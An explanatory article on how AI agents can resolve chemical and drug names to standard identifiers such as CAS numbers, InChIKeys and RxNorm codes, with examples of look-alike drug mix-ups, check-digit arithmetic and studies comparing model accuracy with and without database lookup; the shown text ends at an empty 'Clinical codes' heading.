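# Resolving chemical and drug names to standard identifiers before an AI agent acts

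## How an agent comes to act on the wrong substance

Chemical name resolution means working out which substance a name refers to and recording that substance under a standard code. Chemists, pharmacists and database curators have done this for decades, because one substance usually has several names and different substances can have nearly identical ones. It matters in a new way for AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to take actions such as placing an order or writing a prescription. An agent can go from a name to an order in seconds, without anyone checking in between.

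A doctor might tell a clinic's agent to order the antihistamine hydroxyzine for a patient's itching, 25 mg, one tablet at night. The language model receives the request as text, along with a description of the tools in the clinic's software. It responds with a tool call, a short structured record that names one tool (here, the one that creates medication orders) and fills in the fields the tool needs: drug, strength and frequency. Ordinary software then checks the format of each field and sends the order to the pharmacy.

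Now suppose the drug field holds "hydralazine", which lowers blood pressure. The error may have come from the speech recognition that transcribed the doctor's words, or the model may have written the wrong name itself. Either way, the format check passes because hydralazine is a real drug that also comes in 25 mg tablets. The patient goes home with a drug that doesn't treat the itch and may make them dizzy.

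The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US patient-safety organisation that collects reports of medication errors, describes a similar case that didn't involve an AI agent in *Can We Ensure Medication Safety with the Use of Speech Recognition Software?* A doctor ordered a drug by voice, and the hospital's software offered a list of drugs. The doctor picked procarbazine, a chemotherapy drug, instead of prochlorperazine, which treats nausea. Nobody knows which name the doctor had spoken. A pharmacist saw no history of cancer in the patient's record and phoned to ask what the drug was for.

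According to Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an AI service called Doctronic has renewed prescriptions in Utah since January 2026, and doctors were still reviewing every refill order in July. Patients choose from a list of about 190 medicines, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests it received through September, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The fixed list avoids much of the naming problem because patients never enter a free-form name, though they can still pick the wrong medicine. An agent that takes typed or dictated requests, or reads them from a clinical note, lacks this protection.

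### Names that look or sound alike

Safety specialists call hydroxyzine and hydralazine look-alike, sound-alike names. WHO's *Medication safety for look-alike, sound-alike medicines* attributes confusion between such names to similar spelling and sound, and it can arise between two brand names, two generic names, or one of each. The FDA, the US drug regulator, recommends printing this pair as hydrALAZINE and hydrOXYzine to draw attention to the letters that differ, but an agent reading plain text from a speech recogniser doesn't receive those capitals.

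The names also come in clusters. ISMP's (2024) list of confused drug names pairs hydroxyzine with hydralazine, hydrochlorothiazide, Hydrogesic, hydromorphone and hydroxyurea. ISMP suggests, among other measures, that computer systems require at least the first five letters of a name before showing any matches. This helps only partly here, because typing "hydra" separates hydralazine from the rest, but "hydro" still brings up the other five.

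*The problem of look-alike, sound-alike name errors* (2021) estimates that mix-ups between drug names that look or sound alike occur in 0.00003% to 0.0022% of all prescriptions, or at most about one in 45,000, but account for 6.2% to 14.7% of all medication errors. These figures predate current agents, so they are a poor guide to how often an agent will make the same mistake.

### Why the wrong name arrives without a sign of doubt

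A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. Drug names have systematic endings, so a name ending in "-cillin" is almost always a penicillin-type antibiotic. A model can therefore produce sensible-sounding pharmacology from the ending alone.

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, tested this with made-up drug names such as "dimicillin", which attach invented stems to real drug endings. They asked ten models about these names. Some questions were multiple choice, with "non-existent drug" among the options. Others were phrased like a patient's query, such as whether the drug works for a certain condition. The models accepted the invented drugs more readily than nonsense words without a drug ending, and most of the answers that accepted a false name expressed no uncertainty. Prompting the models to reason step by step generally made them more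 cautious.

Models also rely on name endings to identify real drugs. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, confused antazoline with naphazoline and gave naphazoline's mechanism of action for antazoline. Mo and colleagues asked three small models to identify 70 real drugs that the models recognised mainly by their endings, and to explain each answer. The models chose the right class for between 51 and 65 of the drugs, but their explanations mentioned the ending in at most three cases.

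The 70-drug test covered only models far smaller than those behind today's leading agents, and none of the experiments measured how often an agent writes the wrong name into an order. But they do give a reason to distrust a confident tone, because a model may write the same confident sentence about a drug whether it knows the drug or is relying only on the last six letters of its name.

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the clinical note, have made drug-name errors in practice. Patients' reports of errors in their records prompted Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes one case in which a scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another of similar name. The rest of the note reads normally, so a busy clinician glancing over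 it misses the error.

Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports that 12 of the 20 AI scribes evaluated on simulated conversations in Ontario recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. This result doesn't measure what share of drug names the scribes got wrong. The evaluation was also small, as Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* mentions only two tests. Scribes don't place orders, but an agent that works from their notes starts with whatever drug name they recorded. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) recommended that scribe software make users attest that they have reviewed each note.

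### Five steps from the words to the order

The safeguard puts a lookup and a confirmation between the name and the action. It has five steps:

1. Find the mention. A mention is any word, abbreviation or code in the text that refers to a substance. The doctor's request contains one; a laboratory protocol may contain dozens.

2. Look it up. The agent passes the mention to a resolver, which is a tool or chain of tools such as a database query. The resolver returns canonical identifiers: standard codes, each meant to pick out one substance or product whatever name people use for it.

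3. Choose among candidates. A mention may fit several substances, and the resolver returns them all as a candidate set. If the request and its context settle which one the user means, the agent carries on. If they don't, it holds, meaning that it stops and asks.

4. Read the identity back. The agent shows the user what it found, for example "hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, 25 mg tablet", and waits for confirmation.

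5. Act on the identifier. The tool call carries the code in place of the bare name, so that no later program has to interpret a word again.

How much this helps the doctor depends on where the error occurred. If the request reached the model as hydroxyzine but the model would have written hydralazine into the order, the lookup largely removes the opportunity for that error, because the order's code now comes from the resolver instead of the model's memory. If the speech recogniser had already produced "hydralazine", the first three steps run normally and return hydralazine. The doctor's best chance to notice is then at the fourth step, when the screen shows a blood-pressure drug for a patient with itching.

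The procarbazine case shows that the steps alone are not enough to prevent an error. That hospital's software had a lookup and a list of candidates, and the hospital expected prescribers to review dictated orders before signing, but the wrong drug still got through.

### Resolution in existing chemistry agents

Developers of agents for chemical research already treat resolution as a separate step. In *Molecular LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field and classified 58 papers by how much the agents do without a human. According to the review, an agent must first determine which chemical it is acting on. It maps a name, registry number or drawn structure to a standard representation, using resources such as PubChem, a public database of chemicals, or OPSIN, a program that turns systematic chemical names into structures. It then settles details such as how many hydrogen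 ions the molecule carries. ChemCrow and CACTUS, two of the better-known chemistry agents, both rely on this kind of conversion to use their other tools, and an error at this stage can invalidate every later step.

An agent that starts with the right molecule can still introduce errors later. Chemistry agents repeatedly convert molecules between formats, such as lines of text, graphs of atoms and bonds, and three-dimensional models. A conversion can lose information such as stereochemistry, the arrangement of atoms in space, which can distinguish two otherwise identical molecules. The agent may then, as Li and colleagues put it, "silently operate on a different molecule from the one it started with".

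In the simplest systems Li and colleagues describe, a person or a fixed workflow directs each conversion and catches any loss of chemical identity. An agent that directs its own conversions lacks that check, and an undetected loss in the third round of a ten-round optimisation corrupts every later round. Li and colleagues judge that most current designs still lack systematic checks at these points, but they give no figure for how often identity is lost.

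### Five kinds of error

An agent can end up with the wrong substance in several ways, which differ in where the error begins and what can catch it. The table uses a harmless example in which a schoolteacher asks an agent to order caffeine for a classroom demonstration. Caffeine's Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS) registry number is 58-08-2.

| Error | Definition | Example | Where the safeguard could catch it |
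|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated identifier | A code produced by a model that exists in no registry | The agent writes 58-08-7 from memory | Step 2: the lookup finds no such record |
| Wrong-substance identifier | A real code that belongs to a different substance from the one meant | The agent writes 83-67-0, the code for theobromine, a related compound in cocoa | Step 2, if software compares the name on the record with the mention; otherwise step 4 |
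| Wrong-form identifier | A code for the right parent substance but the wrong salt, hydrate, stereoisomer or product | The agent chooses 69-22-7, the code for caffeine citrate | Step 3, if the candidate set contains both forms; otherwise step 4 |
| Copying slip | A change to the code after a correct lookup | The resolver returns 58-08-2 and the order carries 58-80-2 | Step 5: software compares the order with the lookup result |
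| Wrong request | The user names a substance other than the one they want | The teacher types "theobromine" | Step 4, if the teacher notices |

Fabricated identifiers are the easiest to catch. The last digit of a CAS number is a checksum on the others, and 58-08 requires a 2, so a few lines of code can reject 58-08-7 without a database. An identifier for the wrong substance passes this test and also exists in a registry. An agent that only confirms that its code is real will order theobromine and report success. To catch the error, the agent has to compare the registry record for that code with the name in the request.

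An identifier may point to the wrong form of a substance even when the names match. Caffeine citrate is only about half caffeine by weight, so a teacher who weighs out the usual amount of caffeine but uses the citrate gets about half the intended dose. ISMP's list includes similar pairs of medicines, such as betaine anhydrous and betaine hydrochloride, or metoprolol succinate and metoprolol tartrate. The usual succinate tablet releases its drug slowly over a day, while the ordinary tartrate tablet acts faster and wears off sooner. A prescription for "metoprolol" doesn't specify which form, which is a reason for the agent to hold off. Folic acid and folinic acid, also on the list, have names that differ by one syllable but are different substances, so confusing them is a wrong-substance error.

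Copying errors can look like the other errors. The transposed digits in the table fail the checksum, as a fabricated code might. But if the agent copies from the next row of the candidate set, the order contains a valid code for a different substance. Software can detect both errors by comparing the code in the order with the one the agent chose in step 3. Li and colleagues describe a similar problem, the loss of information between chemical formats, which also requires a comparison with the identity the agent started from.

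A request that names the wrong substance is harder to catch, because the name, record and code all agree. A teacher who believes that theobromine is the stimulant in coffee will confirm the name when the agent reads it back. The pharmacist who stopped the procarbazine order had compared the drug with the patient's condition. An agent can try the same comparison when the request includes a purpose, as the doctor's request did when it mentioned itching. If the teacher had mentioned coffee, the agent would have had reason to ask whether the teacher meant caffeine.

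## Choosing an identifier that separates what must be kept apart

An agent can look up a name successfully and still not know enough to act. "Copper sulfate" can mean a white powder or a blue crystal, and equal weights of the two contain different amounts of copper. "Metoprolol" can mean a tablet that works for a few hours or one that works all day. Some standard codes distinguish these forms and others don't, so the agent's choice of code determines whether the order specifies the form.

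Software computes an InChIKey from a drawing of the molecule, so anyone with the drawing can produce the same key. For the other codes in this section, an organisation keeps a list and assigns each entry a number. These codes can cover details that no drawing shows, such as a tablet's strength, but you need the organisation's list to interpret them.

### How software builds an InChIKey

The InChIKey is a shortened form of the InChI, or International Chemical Identifier, a line of text that describes a molecule. IUPAC, which sets international rules for chemical names, oversees the standard, and the non-profit InChI Trust develops the software. *IUPAC International Chemical Identifier (InChI) Technical Manual* (Stein, Heller and colleagues, 2011) describes how the software removes details that depend only on how someone drew the molecule, numbers the atoms by fixed rules, and writes the result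 as layers of text separated by slashes. Caffeine's InChI begins with "InChI=1S/C8H10N4O2", which gives the version and the formula. The next layers list the connections between atoms and the positions of the hydrogens. Further layers, which caffeine doesn't need, record charge, stereochemistry and isotopes.

An InChI averages 146 characters, according to the InChI Trust's *InChI Technical FAQ (Frequently Asked Questions)*, and search engines handled such long strings badly. The InChIKey solves this with a hash function, a procedure that turns text of any length into a number of fixed length. Nobody can work back from the key to the molecule without a lookup table. Caffeine's key is RYYVLZVUVIJVGH-UHFFFAOYSA-N, and its parts are:

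| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| RYYVLZVUVIJVGH | First block: a 65-bit hash of the formula and connections |
| UHFFFAOY | Second block: a 37-bit hash of stereochemistry and isotopes |
| S | Standard key, made with the default settings |
| A | Version 1 of the InChI |
| N | Number of hydrogen ions added or removed (N for none, M for one removed, O for one added) |

Stereoisomers differ only in how their atoms are arranged in space, so their InChIKeys share the same first block. Fumaric acid, a common food additive, and maleic acid, which irritates skin and eyes, differ only in whether two groups sit on opposite sides of a double bond or on the same side. Their keys are VZCYOOQTPOCHFL-OWOJBTEDSA-N and VZCYOOQTPOCHFL-UPHRSURJSA-N, respectively. Searching by the first block helps find related records, but an agent that accepts a first-block match as proof of identity could order the wrong acid.

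The full key can also fail to separate two drugs. If the drawing omits the stereochemistry, the second block is UHFFFAOY, the same as in caffeine's key. The standard key can't show whether the person drawing didn't know the arrangement or meant an equal mixture of two mirror-image forms. The antidepressant citalopram is such a mixture, and escitalopram is one of its two forms, so a drawing of escitalopram that lacks stereochemistry gets citalopram's key. The maximum daily dose in the US is 20 mg for escitalopram and 40 mg for citalopram.

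### Where the InChIKey splits or merges substances

Tautomers are forms of a molecule that turn into one another when a hydrogen atom moves. A bottle often contains several of them at once, so a buyer wants a single code for all of them. The InChI's designers intended this, but the software recognises only the most common kinds of movement. The InChI Trust (2022) published slides comparing it with a broader set of rules, some of which cover rare cases. Only about 38% of the PubChem compounds tested had the same key for all the tautomers that the broader rules generated.

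Chemical catalogues have a similar problem. *Redesign of Handling of Tautomerism for InChI V2* (Nicklaus and Dhaked, 2017) reports that a catalogue of 5.8 million molecules contained about 31,000 groups of tautomers, nearly all pairs, whose members were listed separately. In one pair, one tautomer was priced at $188 a gram and the other at $300. An agent that treats tautomers as different substances will probably ask an unnecessary question or pay the higher price, which is a fairly mild failure.

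Metals cause a worse problem. The standard InChI removes the bonds between a metal atom and its neighbours, so it also loses how those neighbours are arranged. Blanke, Brammer and colleagues (2024), in *Making the InChI FAIR and sustainable while moving to inorganics*, call most inorganic InChIs "meaningless at the moment".

Cisplatin, a cancer drug, has two chlorine atoms on the same side of a platinum atom. Transplatin has them on opposite sides and isn't an effective cancer drug. The Indian data centre IBDC lists cisplatin under the InChIKey LXZZYRPGZAFOLE-UHFFFAOYSA-L, and the US research centre NCATS lists transplatin under the same key. But the two compounds have different CAS numbers, 15663-27-1 for cisplatin and 14913-33-8 for transplatin.

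The InChI developers have approved a beta version that keeps bonds to metals (NFDI4Chem, *Next steps in InChI taken*). The beta still doesn't distinguish cisplatin from transplatin, because the developers first have to work out how to represent the stereochemistry (Willighagen 2026, *Molecular Inorganics*). Until they do, an agent that handles metal compounds needs a CAS number or UNII as well as an InChI.

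Unrelated molecules can also share a key by pure chance, because a hash has a limited number of possible values. Suppose a database holds *k* molecules with different connections, and the first block has *p* = 2^65 possible values. The database contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1-in-*p* chance of matching, so the expected number of collisions is:

*k*(*k* − 1) / 2*p*

For 100 million molecules this gives about 0.00014. Roughly one such database in 7,400 would contain a collision.

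In *InChIKey collision resistance*, Pletnev, Erin and colleagues (2012) tested whether real keys behave this way. They generated all 67,108,864 stereoisomers of the molecule spongistatin I and found 16,565 collisions in the second block. The formula, with *p* = 2^37, predicts 16,384. The first block was too long for a direct test, so they generated keys for more than 30 billion structures and found that short letter sequences appeared about as often as theory predicts.

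The blog post *InChIKey collision* does report a first-block collision, though, between two molecules, C50H102O and C57H114O. They share the whole key because neither is drawn with stereochemistry that could make the second blocks differ. Both are long branched chains that hardly anyone would order, so an agent's designer can safely ignore chance collisions and focus on missing stereochemistry and metals.

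### CAS numbers and their check digit

The Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS) issues one number for each substance in its registry, which it says holds over 290 million substances. It assigns the numbers in sequence, so they carry no chemical information. Salts, hydrates and stereoisomers get their own numbers. For example, the stereoisomers fumaric acid and maleic acid are 110-17-8 and 110-16-7. The registry also covers many mixtures and polymers. But a CAS number doesn't specify purity or concentration, so hydrochloric acid is 7647-01-0 whether it is concentrated or very dilute.

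WebElements' *CAS Registry number* explains the rule for the check digit using hydrogen. Leave out the final digit, multiply each remaining digit by its position counted from the right, and add the results. The last digit of the total should equal the check digit. For water, 7732-18-5, the sum is:

(8 × 1) + (1 × 2) + (2 × 3) + (3 × 4) + (7 × 5) + (7 × 6) = 105

The total ends in 5, which matches.

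The check catches every swap of two different neighbouring digits in the body of the number. A digit *a* at position *n* + 1 and a digit *b* at position *n* together add (*n* + 1)*a* + *nb* to the total. If someone swaps them, they add (*n* + 1)*b* + *na*, so the total changes by *b* − *a*. Two different digits differ by at least 1 and at most 9, so the change is never a multiple of 10 and the last digit of the total always changes.

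Swapping the last body digit and the check digit can go undetected if the two differ by five. For example, swapping the final two digits of methanol's CAS number, 67-56-1, gives 67-51-6. This passes because its weighted total is 56, which ends in the new check digit, 6. The number 67-51-6 is assigned to 3,5-dimethylpyrazole, a solid that chemists use to make other compounds.

Single wrong digits escape more often. Changing the digit at position *n* by an amount *d* changes the total by *nd*, and the error goes unnoticed when *nd* is a multiple of 10:

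- At positions 1, 3, 7 and 9 this never happens.
- At positions 2, 4, 6 and 8 it happens when the digit changes by five, which is one of the nine possible wrong digits.
- At position 5 it happens whenever the digit changes by an even amount, which is four of the nine.

Water's CAS number has six digits before the check digit, so 54 single-digit errors are possible in them. One error goes undetected at each of positions 2, 4 and 6, and four go undetected at position 5. The check therefore misses seven errors and catches 47, or 87%. One of the missed errors is 7932-18-5, whose total of 115 still ends in the check digit, 5. The check always catches an error in the check digit alone.

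The check also rejects about nine in ten random numbers, since a random final digit is right one time in ten. But about a billion numbers of up to ten digits have a correct check digit, and CAS has around 290 million substances, so a random number that passes has roughly a 29% chance of belonging to a real substance. Numbers that a language model invents aren't random, so that figure is only a rough guide, but it adds to the case for comparing names as well.

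### Check digits in SNOMED CT and the InChIKey

Whatever multipliers it uses, a weighted sum with one decimal check digit, like the CAS scheme, can catch all single-digit errors or all swaps of neighbouring digits, but not both. To catch every single-digit error, each multiplier must share no factor with 10, so it must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. The difference between any two such multipliers is even, so swapping neighbouring digits that differ by five changes the total by a multiple of 10 and goes undetected.

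SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary of clinical terms, avoids this compromise. Its codes have 6 to 18 digits, and the last is a check digit that software calculates with the Verhoeff algorithm. Instead of adding the digits, the algorithm substitutes each one according to its position, then combines them using a table based on the rotations and reflections of a pentagon. The order of these movements affects the result, so swapping two digits does too. The algorithm catches every single-digit error and every swap of different neighbouring digits, including swaps with the check digit. About one random number in ten still passes, as with CAS.

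The InChIKey no longer has a check character. In IUPAC's 2007 trial version, caffeine's key was RYYVLZVUVIJVGH-UHFFFAOYAW, and the final W was a check character. The format changed in 2009. *Standard InChI* (Heller, McNaught and colleagues, 2009) lists the five parts of the new key, the last of which is a letter that records hydrogen ions.

A database lookup mostly makes up for the loss. The first block has about 3.7 × 10^19 possible values, and PubChem holds only around a hundred million compounds, so a typing error there will almost never produce another real key. An error in the last letter is more likely to go unnoticed. For example, changing the N to an M in the key for glycine, an amino acid, gives the key for its negatively charged form. If the agent also has the structure, software can recompute the key from it and compare the two keys, which catches copying errors anywhere in the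 key.

### Copper sulfate with and without water

Suppose a lab protocol calls for 10 g of copper sulfate. The storeroom may have the anhydrous form, a pale powder with CAS number 7758-98-7, or the pentahydrate, blue crystals with five water molecules per copper atom and CAS number 7758-99-8. Both numbers pass the check-digit test, with totals of 147 and 148.

One mole of the anhydrous form weighs 159.602 g, according to Fisher Scientific's *CAS RN 7758-98-7*, and one mole of the pentahydrate weighs 249.68 g, according to Fisher Scientific's *CAS RN 7758-99-8*. Each contains one mole of copper, or 63.55 g. The rest is arithmetic:

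| Form | Share of copper by weight | Copper in 10 g | Amount needed for 0.1 mole of copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anhydrous | 39.8% | 3.98 g | 15.96 g |
| Pentahydrate | 25.5% | 2.55 g | 24.97 g |

If the protocol's author meant the blue pentahydrate crystals and a robot weighs out the same mass of the anhydrous powder, the solution gets 56% more copper than it should. No step looks wrong, because both bottles contain copper sulfate.

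How much the agent needs to know about the copper sulfate depends partly on the unit in the protocol. If the protocol calls for 0.1 mole in water, either the anhydrous or the hydrated form will do, as long as the agent uses the molar mass of the form in the bottle. If it calls for 10 g, the agent has to know which form the author meant, and should not proceed unless the text identifies it with a formula, a molar mass or a word like "blue". If the copper sulfate is there to remove water from a solvent, only the anhydrous form works.

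InChIKeys distinguish anhydrous copper sulfate from the pentahydrate, but they don't show that the two are related. The water counts as part of the formula, so even the first blocks of the keys differ (ARUVKPQLZAKDPS for the anhydrous form and JZCCFEFSEZPSOG for the pentahydrate). A search on an acid's first block would find its stereoisomers but miss its salts and hydrates.

The key also depends on how someone drew the salt. CymitQuimica's *CAS 7758-98-7* shows the anhydrous compound as a copper atom beside a molecule of sulfuric acid, so its key begins with UGWKCNDTYUOTQZ. Fisher Scientific shows the compound as two charged ions, which gives a different key. An agent that compared only keys would conclude that the two suppliers sell different compounds. The CAS numbers agree here, but suppliers can attach the wrong one, and Fisher's page for the anhydrous number includes a product called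 "pentahydrate". For salts and hydrates, the agent should check that the CAS number, molar mass and product name all describe the same form.

### Codes for medicines

The FDA assigns a ten-character code, called a UNII, to substances in the products it regulates. The UNII for transplatin is BW0OY6ZTD4. Different salts, hydrates and stereoisomers get separate UNIIs, much as they get separate CAS numbers. When a substance has no defined structure, the agency can assign a UNII from a description. A UNII identifies a substance in a tablet, but not the tablet's strength or type.

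RxNorm, which the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) maintains, goes further. It has concepts at several levels of detail, and each concept has its own RxCUI. NLM's *Appendix 5* lists the levels, which RxNorm calls term types. These are the ones an agent is most likely to need:

| Level | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredient | Active substance | Fluoxetine |
| Precise ingredient | Usually a salt or isomer | Fluoxetine hydrochloride |
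| Clinical drug component | Ingredient and strength | Fluoxetine 4 mg/mL |
| Clinical drug | Ingredient, strength and dose form | Fluoxetine 4 mg/mL oral solution |
| Branded drug | Clinical drug and brand | Fluoxetine 4 mg/mL oral solution [Prozac] |
| Generic or branded pack | A set of drugs or strengths in one package | 11 varenicline 0.5 mg tablets and 42 varenicline 1 mg tablets |

An RxCUI is a plain number with no check digit, and it doesn't indicate how specific a concept it identifies. One valid RxCUI for fluoxetine might identify the substance in general, while another identifies a particular oral solution. The agent should store the term type with the number, and the ordering tool should reject an ingredient code where it needs a clinical drug. Otherwise a later program has to guess the missing strength or form, which the lookup was supposed to prevent.

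SNOMED CT has similar levels, with separate concepts for substances, medicinal products and clinical drugs. RxNorm includes many of SNOMED CT's drug concepts, as NLM's *RxNorm Technical Documentation* explains, so software can often translate between the two. An agent in a British hospital would more likely use the NHS dictionary of medicines and devices, which uses SNOMED CT codes.

ATC codes, which a World Health Organization centre in Oslo maintains, group drugs by the organ they act on and how they work. Metoprolol's code is C07AB02, where C means the cardiovascular system, 07 means beta blockers, and the remaining characters narrow it down to the substance. The codes are mainly for statistics on drug use, and they merge salts, strengths and most dose forms. They can also split a single substance by use, so aspirin has one code as a painkiller and another for preventing blood clots. An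 agent can use ATC codes to notice that a patient already takes another beta blocker, but they are far too broad for an order.

At the other extreme, national product codes identify packages. The US National Drug Code (NDC) traditionally has ten digits in three segments, for the company, the product and the package size. The same generic tablet has a different NDC for each manufacturer, and usually for each bottle size. Because the segments vary in length, two different codes can become identical if a program strips the hyphens. For example, 1234-5678-90 and 12345-678-90 would both become 1234567890. Germany and other countries have their own product codes.

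### The two metoprolols

Metoprolol tartrate and metoprolol succinate share an ingredient-level RxCUI and an ATC code, so an agent that stores only one of those codes can't tell which salt was meant. The two salts have different UNIIs and different precise-ingredient RxCUIs. Entries at the clinical-drug level also include strength and dose form, such as a 50 mg oral tablet of metoprolol tartrate or a 50 mg 24-hour extended-release tablet of metoprolol succinate.

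Strength doesn't distinguish the succinate tablet from the ordinary tartrate tablet, since both are labeled 50 mg. (The succinate tablet contains 47.5 mg of the succinate salt, which its US label gives as equivalent to 50 mg of the tartrate.) The choice matters to the patient because, of the two, only the succinate tablet is approved in the US to treat heart failure.

The clinical-drug code is safer to put in the order than a code for the salt, because it includes the release form explicitly. The slow release comes from the way the manufacturer makes the tablet, and some countries also sell slow-release tablets of the tartrate. A salt code that identifies the right kind of tablet in an American pharmacy may therefore not do so elsewhere.

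A doctor's request for "metoprolol 50 mg once a day" may mean the succinate, since patients usually take the ordinary tartrate tablet more than once a day. The agent therefore has reason to suggest the succinate when it asks which form the doctor meant, but it shouldn't choose from the schedule alone, because the doctor may have made a mistake about the schedule.

### Matching the identifier to the task

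Software can look up a general code from a specific one, such as the code for the active ingredient in a branded tablet. Going from the ingredient to a product means choosing among several. An agent should therefore keep the most specific identifier that the request and its context support, and look up broader ones when a task requires them.

The identifier shouldn't add detail that nobody supplied. If the agent takes the first metoprolol product in the candidate set, the code looks precise but rests on a guess. A prescription tied to one manufacturer's bottle may also fail at a pharmacy that stocks an identical tablet from another company.

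The table gives the least specific identifier that is safe for five common tasks, along with any detail that the code leaves out.

| Task | Least specific safe identifier | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a reagent | CAS number of the exact salt, hydrate or stereoisomer, with purity and concentration | A general name or a first-block match can bring the wrong form. The CAS number doesn't cover purity or concentration. |
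| Weighing a reagent | CAS number and molar mass of the form in the bottle, with the lot number if water content or purity varies | The mass needed depends on what is actually on the shelf, which may differ from the form in the protocol. |
| Prescribing | RxCUI for a clinical drug, or for a branded drug if brands aren't interchangeable | An ingredient code leaves out the strength and dose form, including whether a tablet releases its drug slowly. |
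| Dispensing | National product code, such as the NDC | The pharmacist hands over a particular package, and needs the manufacturer and package size for stock checks and recalls. |
| Checking an interaction | Ingredient-level RxCUI for every active ingredient, with the route if the drug goes on the skin or in the eye | Most interactions depend on the active substance, whatever its salt or brand. An ATC class alone would raise many false alarms. |

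## How accurately models supply identifiers, with and without lookup

An agent's language model can write an identifier from memory or call a tool that fetches it from a registry. Several research teams have compared the two methods for drug codes and clinical codes. Others have measured how well models convert between chemical names and structures without tools.

The results depend on how each test defines success. Some tests check only whether a code exists, so a real but wrong code can pass.

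### Drug codes from memory

Ahn, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested a system that maps medical terms to OMOP in *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization*. OMOP (Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership) is a common data format that lets researchers combine health records from different hospitals. Each concept in OMOP has a number called a concept ID. For drugs, the system prefers concepts that OMOP takes from RxNorm, but a drug's concept ID is a different number from its RxCUI.

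The system runs on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. The model interprets a term and searches Athena, the online home of the OMOP vocabularies. Athena returns several candidates, and the model picks one and explains its choice. The prompt includes an instruction not to invent IDs.

In the first test, the model coded 48 medication terms, once with the search tool and once without it. Without the tool, it got none right. Five of its codes (10.4%) didn't exist, and the other 43 (89.6%) were real codes that belonged to something else. With the tool, it returned a real code for all 48 terms. The search raised the average time per term from 2.1 to 5.5 seconds.

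The 43 real but wrong codes are more worrying than the five invented ones, because software that only checked whether a code exists would pass them. The wrong codes were probably so often real because OMOP concept IDs are plain whole numbers with no check digit, and there are millions of them, so an invented number often matches a real concept. RxCUIs are also plain numbers, so an agent that writes them from memory may run a similar risk.

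### Why a 100% success rate isn't accuracy

In the 48-term test, Ahn and colleagues counted any valid concept ID as a success, even if it was the wrong one for the term. The 100% success rate therefore means that the tool always led to a real code. With only 48 terms, even that is uncertain, because a system that fails on 6% of terms could still pass them all by luck.

The second test did measure whether the codes were right. It used 150 terms for medicines, measurements and procedures from the records of a Texas health system, where human experts had already mapped every term for everyday use. Two other medical experts rated the old and new mappings, each taking half of the terms. The system found a real code for all 150 terms, and the earlier human mappings had one for 142. These are the ratings for those 142:

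| Rating | System with lookup | Earlier human mappings |
|---|---|---|
| Best match | 99 (69.7%) | 91 (64.1%) |
| Usable | 31 (21.8%) | 16 (11.3%) |
| Completely wrong | 12 (8.5%) | 35 (24.6%) |

The system did better than the mappings already used in a working hospital database. However, it also returned 12 codes that exist but are completely wrong, and all 12 would count as successes by the measure used in the first test.

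The 8.5% covers all three kinds of term together, because the team didn't report them separately, so it isn't an error rate for drugs alone. Because the sample had only 142 terms, the true rate for such a mixture could plausibly be between about 5% and 14%. Codes in the "usable" row may not suit every task. A code for metoprolol in general may be good enough for research on heart drugs, but a pharmacy can't fill a prescription from it.

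### Matching drug names to vocabulary entries

Two teams have tested lookup on drugs alone. Kimura, Kawakami and colleagues mapped Japanese medicines to RxNorm and an international extension of it in *Mapping Drug Terms via Integration of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Algorithm*. They translated each name into English, then found the 20 drug entries and the one ingredient entry closest to it by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that similar texts get similar lists. A language model then chose up to five of these entries.

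With embeddings alone, the top five results contained a suitable entry for 64% of the drugs. Adding a language model raised this to 83% with Mistral 7B, 90% with GPT-3.5 and 94% with Mixtral 8x7B, all of which are now old.

An agent using these candidates would place fewer than 94% of orders correctly. It must choose one entry, and the grading gave partial credit for the right ingredient in the wrong strength or form. Two pharmacists checked the candidates and found a full match of ingredient, strength and form for only 137 of 200 sampled drugs (68.5%). For the other 63, the best available choice was a partial match.

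In *Lettuce*, Mitchell-White, Omidvar and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test that required the model to write the exact name of the right OMOP concept. They tested small open models because Lettuce is an open-source mapping tool that hospitals can run on their own computers. One dataset contained 218 drugs from trials at Nottingham University Hospitals. The other contained 400 medicines that people in a Singapore health study had reported to nurses, and it included brand names, abbreviations and misspellings.

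The table shows how often two kinds of search returned the right concept in their top ten results, and how often Gemma 3, the most accurate model when given search results, named that concept.

| Method | Nottingham drugs | Singapore medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, top ten | 50.9% | 10.3% |
| Best embedding search, top ten | 79.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemma 3 from memory | 64.2% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 3 with search results, best setup | 89.9% | 45.5% |

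The wording of the input affected accuracy more than the method did. The same model was right nine times in ten on hospital drug names and less than half the time on names people gave from memory. Ahn and colleagues cite a similar gap for Usagi, a widely used word-matching tool, which reached 90% accuracy on common medications and 70% on randomly chosen ones.

Search results raised the odds of a correct answer by 62% across models and datasets, though a few combinations of model and dataset did slightly worse with them.

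Gemma 3 reached 45.5% accuracy with the keyword search, even though that search put the right concept in the top ten only about a tenth of the time. In at least three-quarters of its right answers, then, the model wrote a name that wasn't on the list. The search results may have helped mainly by showing it how entries in the vocabulary are worded. A model with a lookup tool can still answer largely from memory, so Lettuce checks the model's answer against the vocabulary before returning a concept.

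### Clinical codes

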